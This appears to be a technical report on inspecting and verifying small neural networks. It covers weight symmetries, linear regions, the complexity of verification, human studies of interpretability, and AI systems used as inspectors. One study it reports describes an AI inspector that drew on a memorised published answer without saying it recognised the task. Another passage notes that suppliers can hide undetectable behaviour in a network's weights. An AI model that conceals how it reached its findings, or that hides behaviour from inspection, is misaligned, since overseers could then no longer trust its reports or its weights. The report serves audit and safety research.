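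Researchers can also use written networks to test whether automated inspectors give the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to Tracr, an earlier tool that compiles programs into the weights of a transformer, and to WeightBench, a set of 42 tasks from November 2026 that tests how well language models read, repair and write weights. Such tests tend to use tidy weights that somebody chose for a reason. An inspector that can read a weight of exactly 4 in a written network may still fail on a trained one, where the same job could be spread over a dozen nodes with weights like 0.37.

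## What mathematics says weights and test patterns can settle

A theorem covers every network of a given type, including those an engineer has yet to inspect, while experiments cover only the networks that someone has trained. Mathematicians have worked out how far a network's behaviour determines its weights, how many test patterns are enough to rule out a fault, and how quickly the work of checking a network can grow with its number of nodes.

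### One function, many tables of weights

Fuel-tank network B adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Listing its two nodes in the opposite order changes the table of weights but not the output. Multiplying a node's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves the output, and so the alarm's behavior, unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

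A ReLU node's incoming weights alone can't show how important it is, and neither can its outgoing weight alone, because the node can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. The product of the incoming and outgoing weights doesn't depend on this scale, and neither does the node's contribution to the output. Rescaling also makes clustering unreliable, because stretching the activation table in one direction can move patterns from one cluster to another.

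Hidden nodes also commonly use tanh, which maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of a node's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. With 10 tanh nodes, reordering the nodes and flipping signs gives about 3.7 billion tables of weights that compute the same function.

In 1992, Sussmann proved that a network with one layer of tanh nodes usually has no other freedoms. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem. A network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

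1. A node's outgoing weights are all zero.
2. A node's incoming weights are all zero.
3. Two nodes have the same incoming weights and the same bias.
4. Two nodes have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller one computes the same function. Two irreducible networks that compute the same function have the same number of nodes, and reordering the nodes and flipping signs turns one network into the other.

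An inspector can check all four conditions by reading the weights. If none holds, every node is necessary, and no other network of this type and size computes the same function, apart from reordered and sign-flipped copies. The function therefore determines the weighted sum inside each node, up to sign, however the network was trained.

Farrugia-Roberts also gives a procedure that works for reducible networks. It removes nodes that have no effect, moves constant nodes into the output bias, merges duplicates, flips signs to a standard form and sorts the nodes. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same result for both. An engineer could use it to check whether a supplier's new version of a network computes a different function from the old one.

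Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that if the two functions agree throughout any small patch of inputs, they agree on all inputs, because tanh is so smooth that its values on a patch determine the rest. But a patch contains infinitely many points, so no list of test patterns can directly establish that the functions agree throughout it. The theorem also applies to sigmoid nodes, since a sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

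The guarantee fails for reducible networks. If two identical nodes have outgoing weights of 0.5 each, any other pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same output, including 3 and −2. An inspector who saw 3 and −2 might conclude that the second node opposes the first.

It also requires exact equality, whereas two training runs on the same task give functions that are only close. Suppose a network contains this pair of nodes:

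$$100\tanh(1.001x)-100\tanh(x)$$

The pair's outgoing weights look enormous, but it never adds more than about 0.045 to the output, so a network without it would behave almost identically. Bioli and colleagues prove that if networks of the same size come ever closer to the function of a network with no redundant nodes, their weights must stay bounded. But the theorem gives no figure for how close the weights must be when the outputs differ by, say, 0.01.

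With more layers, uniqueness needs further conditions. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved it for tanh networks with several hidden layers if, among other things, no weight or bias is zero and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Trained weights would almost always satisfy these conditions, but weights rounded to whole numbers might not.

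ReLU networks have an additional freedom because of this identity:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$$

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses it to build two networks that compute the same function:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

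For the input (0,0), all three nodes of $f$ are off, all three nodes of $g$ are on, and both networks output −6. For (3,0), the activations are 1, 0 and 0 in $f$ and 0, 4 and 1 in $g$, and both networks output −5. Each node in $g$ is on where its partner in $f$ is off, so inspectors who labelled nodes by when they are active would give partner nodes opposite labels.

Reversing a node in this way changes the output by a linear term. Here the three terms are $x_1+x_2-2$, $-x_1-1$ and $-x_2-1$, which add up to −4, so changing the output bias from −6 to −10 keeps the output the same. Ramakrishnan proves that the only other ways to change the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer without changing its output are reordering, rescaling and changes that redundant nodes allow. The terms seldom cancel by chance, and an arbitrarily small change to any table of weights can leave only reordering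 and rescaling possible. The example disproves a simpler rule in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), that changes beyond reordering and rescaling are possible only when two nodes switch on along the same line, because its three nodes switch on along three different lines.

In deeper ReLU networks, minimal size no longer guarantees unique weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that almost every layout has some weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct networks with no superfluous nodes whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes one cause. If the activations in one layer always satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as $h_3=h_1+h_2$, a node in the next layer can take either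 $h_3$ or $h_1+h_2$ as input with the same result.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that a network with two hidden layers can compute the same function as a network with one. For example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ both limit $x$ to the range from 0 to 1. An inspector might describe the deeper network as a two-stage process, although computing the function does not require two stages.

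### The same alarm with a different explanation

The same identity gives a third fuel-tank network, C, which has three nodes:

$$C_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad C_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad C_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

$$y_C=2C_1-C_2+C_3$$

For readings between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is simply $x_1$ and $C_3$ is simply $x_2$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the output is $2(x_1-x_2)-x_1+x_2=x_1-x_2$. If $x_1<x_2$, then $C_1$ is off and the output is $x_2-x_1$. Network C therefore gives the absolute difference of the readings, just as network B does:

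| Readings | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $y_C$ | $y_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5,0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7,0.4) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.2,0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An inspector would describe network B as two detectors, one for when the first sensor reads higher and one for when the second does. In network C, two nodes copy the sensors and a third makes a correction when the first sensor reads higher. No node in C detects that the second sensor reads higher.

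The accounts differ even more when the inspector removes nodes. Without $C_2$, network C outputs 1 for a full tank, so the inspector would reasonably conclude that $C_2$ prevents false alarms. Network B has no such node, because removing either of its nodes can only lower the output. Both accounts are true, and more test patterns within the sensor range cannot show that one is better, because the two networks' outputs always match.

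*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls a description faithful if its outputs stay within a stated error of the network's. Several descriptions of one network can pass this test at different levels of detail. The complete table of weights always passes, even though it doesn't explain how the network works.

If the team replaced network B with network C, every proof about the output would still hold within the sensor range, but the engineers would have to redo every link between a neuron and a feature, because each link applies only to one particular set of weights. Safety requirements usually concern the output, so a description of the whole function, such as "the absolute difference of the readings", is more useful evidence than a description of the neurons.

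The weights still matter because they show where the two networks' outputs differ. If the first sensor breaks and reads −0.6 while the second correctly reads 0, network B outputs 0.6 and sounds the alarm. In network C, all three nodes are off, so it outputs 0 and the alarm stays silent. An inspector who reads the weights can see that $C_2$ and $C_3$ ignore negative readings and ask whether the sensors ever produce them.

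### How many test patterns are enough

A list of test patterns that somebody chose without looking at the weights can always miss a fault. Write $s$ for the sum of the two readings, and suppose an engineer subtracts the following from network B's output:

$$10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)-20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.3)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.4)$$

These three extra nodes add up to a spike that is zero when $s$ is below 1.2 or above 1.4 and rises to 1 at $s=1.3$. The faulty network still passes the four original tests, and it would pass a test of every combination of 0, 0.5 and 1. But at (1, 0.3), network B outputs 0.7 and the faulty network outputs −0.3, so the alarm fails although the sensors disagree badly. A denser list of patterns would catch this spike, but larger weights could make a narrower spike that fits between the new patterns.

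Knowing the weights helps because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each node in a single hidden layer is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other. With two inputs, the boundary is a straight line. These boundaries divide the input space into linear regions. Within each region the same nodes are active, so the network is a single linear formula there.

For $n$ ReLU nodes in one layer and $d$ inputs, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the largest possible number of regions as

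$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ nodes out of $n$. For two inputs, they explain the formula by drawing the lines one at a time. The plane starts as one piece. If $m$ lines are already there, a new line can cross each of them once, which divides the new line into $m+1$ segments. Each segment cuts one existing piece in two, so the new line adds $m+1$ pieces. Ten lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

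With 50 nodes and five inputs, the maximum number of regions is 2,369,936. With $n$ nodes and at least as many inputs, the maximum is $2^n$. A ReLU network the size of the largest sonar network, with 60 inputs and 24 hidden nodes, could have 16,777,216 regions, but Gorman and Sejnowski had only 208 echoes. Many networks have fewer regions than the maximum. Network B has two of a possible four because both its nodes switch along the line $x_1=x_2$. The faulty version with the spike has eight of a possible 16.

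Checking the corners of each region can be enough, but checking one pattern in each region is not, because it tests the formula at a single point. Suppose the alarm must sound whenever the first sensor reads at least 0.6 higher than the second. Within the sensor range, these readings form a triangle with corners (0.6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.4). Network B is a single linear formula there, and its outputs at the corners are 0.6, 1 and 0.6. All three are above 0.5, so the requirement holds throughout the triangle.

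This holds because every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear formula's output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. For example, the point (0.9, 0.1) is a quarter of (0.6, 0), half of (1, 0) and a quarter of (1, 0.4). The same weighted average of the outputs is 0.15 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.8, which is 0.9 − 0.1. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so no point in the triangle can give less than 0.6.

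In the faulty network, the boundaries of the three extra nodes divide the triangle and create four more corners. At one of them, (1, 0.3), the output is −0.3, so the corner check finds the fault. It would find the fault however narrow the spike was, because the output on each piece is lowest at one of that piece's corners.

The argument needs two conditions:

- **The region is bounded.** Without limits on the sensors, the region $x_1\ge x_2$ has no corners at all, and network B's output grows for ever.
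- **The property is linear.** Suppose a network should compute $x^2$ but computes $x$ instead. On the region from 0 to 1, it is exactly right at both corners and wrong by 0.25 in the middle.

Testing every corner is practical for a network with one hidden layer and few inputs. A network with $n$ hidden nodes and $d$ inputs has $n+2d$ boundaries, one for each node and two for the upper and lower limits of each input. A corner is a point where $d$ boundaries meet, so there are at most $\binom{n+2d}{d}$ corners. That is 91 for 10 nodes and two inputs, and about 5.5 million for 50 nodes and five inputs, which a computer can test quickly. A condition in the requirement, such as the gap of 0.6, adds one more boundary.

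With many inputs, there are too many corners to list. The highway motion predictor has 84 inputs, so its input range alone would have $2^{84}$ corners, about $2\times10^{25}$. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, explains that once every ReLU node is fixed as on or off, checking a linear property becomes a linear program, a standard problem type that computers solve efficiently. The computer can then find the worst corner of a region without listing the others. This also works for networks with several hidden layers.

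An engineer who claims to have covered every linear region should say what counts as one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions in use. In their example, a network with six hidden nodes has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. Counting each on/off combination separately is the safest choice for inspection, because the corner argument applies to each combination. Sigmoid and tanh networks have no linear regions, so the corner check doesn't work for them.

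### Why checking can become infeasible

The remaining problem is the number of regions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given input breaks the requirement, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

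In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. One part was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted values in between. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has $n$ statements, each true or false, and $m$ conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each statement:

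1. For each statement, two nodes compute $|x-\tfrac12|$, in the same way that network B computes a difference. This reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1.
2. For each condition, one node outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. The output adds the results for the statements and subtracts those for the conditions.

The output can reach $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Anyone who can tell whether the network ever outputs $n/2$ can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Such puzzles are the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

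This result concerns how the work grows as networks get larger. It does not make any particular small network hard to check. A network with 300 hidden nodes could encode a puzzle with 50 statements and 200 conditions, which ordinary puzzle-solving software handles easily. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The computer can try every on/off combination and solve one linear program for each. But the fixed limit hides a large cost, because each extra node doubles the number of combinations:

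| ReLU nodes | On/off combinations | Most regions with one hidden layer and five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 638 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,700 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 2,369,936 |
| 300 | about $2\times10^{90}$ | about 20 billion |

The number of inputs can therefore matter as much as the number of nodes. An exhaustive check is feasible for a network with 50 nodes and five inputs, but might not be for one with 50 nodes and 84 inputs.

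Many combinations of on and off nodes are impossible. For example, if two nodes receive the same input with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, they can't both be on. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues studied a network with 19 ReLU nodes. Listing all 524,288 combinations before testing any was impractical with their software, so they discarded impossible combinations after each layer. They could then reuse the remaining list for every property they checked. Katz and colleagues could prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each because their program could ignore many of the nodes during the search.

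The same limit applies to people who read weights. An inspection method that was always right and stayed fast as networks grew could solve every NP-complete problem quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, any method must sometimes be slow or wrong, or work only on networks with a helpful structure. In practice, proving that a network has a fault is easier than proving it has none, because a single input that anyone can run is enough to show a fault, while ruling out faults requires accounting for every region.

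Complete explanations can be hard to produce too. The most exact account of a ReLU network is a list of its regions with a formula for each. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting these regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. A computer can quickly decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, but this is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, so there is probably no fast general method for telling whether such a network does more than compute a single weighted sum. These results again describe how the work grows with the size of the network, and a computer can list all 56 regions of a network with 10 nodes and two inputs almost at once.

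Cryptographic results show that an untrusted supplier can hide some kinds of behaviour in a network so that nobody can efficiently find them, even with full access to the weights.

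## Experiments on people who judge models by looking inside

Most faults in networks are accidents that nobody tried to hide. Finding them depends partly on the inspector. Researchers have studied inspectors by giving them models with known faults.

### Visible weights and an overpriced apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some had a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half could see the weights, and half saw only the predictions. The models gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came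 almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then worked through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

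People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights of either model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. Seeing the weights therefore made them worse at correcting a large mistake. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In both experiments, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

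Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. People who could see the weights had also just worked out the model's high prediction for themselves, and may have stuck to it.

The third experiment suggests a remedy. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and visible weights then did no detectable harm. This experiment also differed from the first in other ways, so the improvement may have had another cause. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants, the researchers reduced this uncertainty by randomly choosing half to see a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but made no significant difference when they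 did.

Someone inspecting a small network can make the same kind of blind prediction by writing down the correct output for each test pattern before seeing any activations. Warnings are harder to arrange, because somebody has to know which inputs are unusual. Showing inspectors fewer numbers might also help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analysed an audit of a language model for a bias introduced by training, and calculated that the three most important internal features held nearly all the useful information. However, the analysis used a language model in place of human judges.

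Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's fault by reading the same weights that misled the participants. They noticed how much the model would add for extra bathrooms and then designed the three-bathroom apartment. They were looking for an input that would make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A certification engineer's task is closer to the researchers' task.

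### Running a tiny network by hand

The apartment models had no hidden nodes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to calculate the outputs of three types of model, including ReLU networks with only three nodes in a hidden layer. A form led them through the arithmetic to a yes-or-no answer. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no spaces to redo it. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried:

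| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum) | 64% | 62% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% |

After Slack and colleagues corrected for the number of statistical tests they had run, they could not distinguish the 54 percent from the 50 percent that guessing would give.

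One of the study's printed examples suggests that training would help a great deal. The network has two layers of three ReLU nodes, and the first input changes from −85 to −89. In the second layer, two nodes have totals of about −221 and −85, and the change pushes both further below zero, so they stay off. The third node also stays off because its incoming weights are all zero to the precision shown. The answer remains "no". Anyone who understands ReLU can see this without recalculating, but the participants had learned only how to fill in the form.

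Weights are also easier to use when a model behaves linearly. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of 340 people, found that weights helped most in predicting the output of a wine-quality model, whose features had linear effects, while rules helped most with a less linear model that predicted whether mushrooms were edible. A ReLU network is linear only within each region of its input space, so an inspector who learns how it responds to one input may be wrong about its response to another input that switches a node on.

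### How doctors recognised the asthma fault

One famous example of experts successfully reviewing a readable model comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, included a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

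*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted asthmatic patients quickly, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that was preventing those deaths.

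In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues later trained a different readable model on data from 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and an expert can delete or redraw any of these curves. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

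The asthma fault was visible partly because asthma was a recorded input and the model had a separate rule or curve for it. Even people without medical training would question the rule, and the doctors could explain the pattern because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. In a neural network, by contrast, the effect of asthma could be spread over many hidden nodes that also respond to age and blood pressure.

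The team inferred that neural networks trained on the same patients had learned the fault too, but nobody saw it in the networks themselves. The team rejected the networks mainly because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. An engineer with a small network could likewise train a readable model on the network's training data. This can expose faults in the data, but it can't show how they affected the network.

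The inspector also has to know what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that the pneumonia model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing treatment. The same model, with the same weights, needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets treatment.

The story is persuasive evidence that experts can catch faults that accuracy tests miss, but it does not show how often they do. Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns the readable rules failed to reveal. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested 12 clinicians on eight risk curves and surfaces of this type. The clinicians judged 83 percent of true-or-false statements correctly, and their median self-rated certainty was "certain". More complex curves were harder to read.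 Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, add that equally accurate models of this kind can contradict each other, so an expert might approve a pattern that another training method would have reversed.

### False cues that nobody mentions

A network can also rely on a cue that nobody thought to list as an input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues altered training pictures so that image networks would learn a false cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one case, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other pictures made it give the associated answer more than 85 percent of the time.

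They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Sound network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, told |
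|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who knew nothing about the cue, explanations lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Only people who knew about possible cues and saw scores for the importance of named concepts gave the faulty network a low rating. The tool that computes these scores can only test concepts that somebody has already named. When Adebayo and colleagues gave it only ordinary medical concepts, its scores did not reliably separate faulty networks from sound ones.

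An inspector who picks test patterns based on their own idea of the task has the same problem. The patterns tend to confirm that idea because they leave out whatever the inspector did not think of. For example, all four fuel-tank patterns fitted the false label "both sensors high".

Adebayo and colleagues used networks much larger than a small certified one and showed participants explanations instead of weights. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes their pessimism, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

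A team could use the same method to check inspectors. It would plant faults in some copies of a network, mix them with sound copies, and ask an inspector to sort them without revealing how many are faulty. The sound copies test for false alarms, which inspectors can also raise. In the X-ray experiments, tools that highlight pixels often marked the hospital tag even when the network did not use it.

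The number of planted faults limits what the team can conclude. An inspector who finds all 20 of 20 planted faults might still miss up to 14 percent of similar ones, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result is also weak evidence about types of fault that nobody thought to plant. These studies show planted faults can measure an inspector's performance, but they do not test whether the exercise improves it.

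### Explanations that sound right

Experienced people also accept explanations too easily. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use standard tools to examine a model that predicted income. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise:

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Old data applied to the present day | 10 of 11 |
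| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| The same job category under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants found an average of about 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

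The researchers had created the problem with ages by changing the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. One participant saw the spike and didn't know why it was there, but concluded that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine learning practitioners. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. One of them explained that a college education, a full-time job and marriage pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". More experienced participants were less likely to be misled.

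An engineer could likewise conclude that a hidden node detects vehicles on the left because it is active for most patterns that contain one, and find a plausible excuse for the exceptions. The sonar researchers noticed a resemblance to human listeners only after training the network, so they had little protection against this kind of reasoning.

A second inspector working independently might question the first inspector's explanation. As a rough estimate from the counts in the table, a random pair of the 11 data scientists would have found about 3.7 of the six problems between them, and a random group of three about 4.4. The gain is limited because people tended to miss the same problems. A group of three would still have missed the duplicated job category 73 percent of the time.

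### How often inspectors agree

Inspectors can agree often without learning anything from the network. If two inspectors each pass 90 percent of nodes at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The two random inspectors would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

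In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged explanations of 40 features inside a language model. They agreed on whether an explanation was plausible in 92.5 percent of cases (kappa 0.83), but kappa fell to 0.58 on how each feature's response to inputs related to its effect on outputs. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), kappa was 0.8 for the quality of finished descriptions but only 0.46 for whether an experiment properly tested an explanation. That study then used the lower of the two ratings, a sensible rule for safety work.

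Nine evaluators in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did much worse. They gave the same score 32 percent of the time, and a version of kappa for larger groups was about −0.02, no better than chance. The paper attributes this to differences in expertise that made some evaluators stricter, and notes that 78 percent of scores were within one point of each other. The 78 percent figure is weak evidence of agreement, because evaluators who mostly give middling scores will usually be within one point of each other whatever they are rating.

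In all three studies, people rated finished explanations. Certification would need inspectors who start with the same network and explain it separately. Their explanations could differ without either being wrong, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid explanations of a single tiny network. Comparing the inspectors' predictions of the network's outputs for new inputs would be more informative than comparing their explanations.

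### AI systems as inspectors

An AI system can run far more experiments than a person. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspector built from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model. In six tasks, it had to explain parts of other language models that human experts had already explained. For each part, it proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and revised its answer, using about 14 tool calls on average. Its explanations were fairly close to the experts'. A simpler version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step did about as well.

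Matching the experts was an unreliable test. Claude could recite the published explanation for one task from memory when asked directly, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the inspection. For another task, it guessed something close to the published answer without running any experiments.

Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for the task the AI had memorised. The AI's accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled. So the AI was using the evidence, but memory may have helped it when less of the data was scrambled. Its answers also varied considerably between runs.

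The experts were sometimes wrong too. They had said that one part of a model attends to the previous word or word fragment, but the AI's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous word or fragment received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

An AI system is unlikely to have memorised a company's new 20-node network, but it could easily guess what the nodes do. If the inputs are labelled as distances to nearby vehicles, it can write a plausible account of a lane-change network without looking at the weights. Newer models have more background knowledge and may guess even better. An engineer can check for guessing by hiding the input names, or by supplying scrambled activations and seeing whether the explanation changes.

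Using several AI systems helps only if they work from different evidence. *DECODE* (2026) compares explanations from three language models and scores how well they agree. But three systems that were given only the four original fuel-tank patterns could all produce the explanation "both sensors high", so each system should choose its own test patterns.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools for reading a network's internals gave AI inspectors no clear gains. That finding comes from language models and may not apply to small networks, where an AI system can read every weight directly.

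### From paid volunteers to certification engineers

None of these experiments tested certification engineers. The apartment study's participants earned a few dollars for a short task, and nobody asked them to look for faults. An engineer would have days to work, could run the network on any input, and would know that the goal was to find faults. The size of the effects in lay participants is therefore weak evidence of how many faults an engineer would miss.

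The underlying problems probably carry over to engineers, because the data scientists and clinicians had relevant training and still made confident mistakes. Overload could be worse for them, since they would face hundreds of weights instead of two or eight, as well as unnamed hidden nodes. But the evidence on specialists is thin. Kaur and colleagues observed only 11 people at one company, and several of the main studies share authors at Microsoft Research.

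A regulator could measure the effect of looking inside directly by giving engineers small networks with planted faults and randomly choosing who may see the weights and activations. The other engineers should get the same amount of time to test the networks through their outputs, because engineers who read weights could have spent that time running tests.

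## Inspection compared with formal verification and coverage testing

Instead of inspecting a network's weights, engineers could use two methods from ordinary software engineering. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a range, and coverage testing measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. Like inspection, verification depends on the weights, but a computer processes them, and nobody has to understand what any node does.

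### A proof about sideways speed

Cheng and colleagues tried to verify that their 84-input highway motion predictor keeps the mean of the predicted leftward velocity below a threshold whenever a vehicle is on the left. They used a solver to search for the largest value this mean could take over all such inputs, which an inspector cannot determine from a list of test patterns.

The solver needs the network as a set of linear constraints. The weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU node is not, so each node gets a switch $d$, which is 1 when the node is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the node's total $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The standard constraints on its activation $h$ are:

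$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,d,\qquad h\le z-l(1-d)$$

If $d=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h=z$. If $d=0$, the first and third force $h=0$. Engineers call these mixed-integer constraints because the switches must be whole numbers while the other variables can vary continuously.

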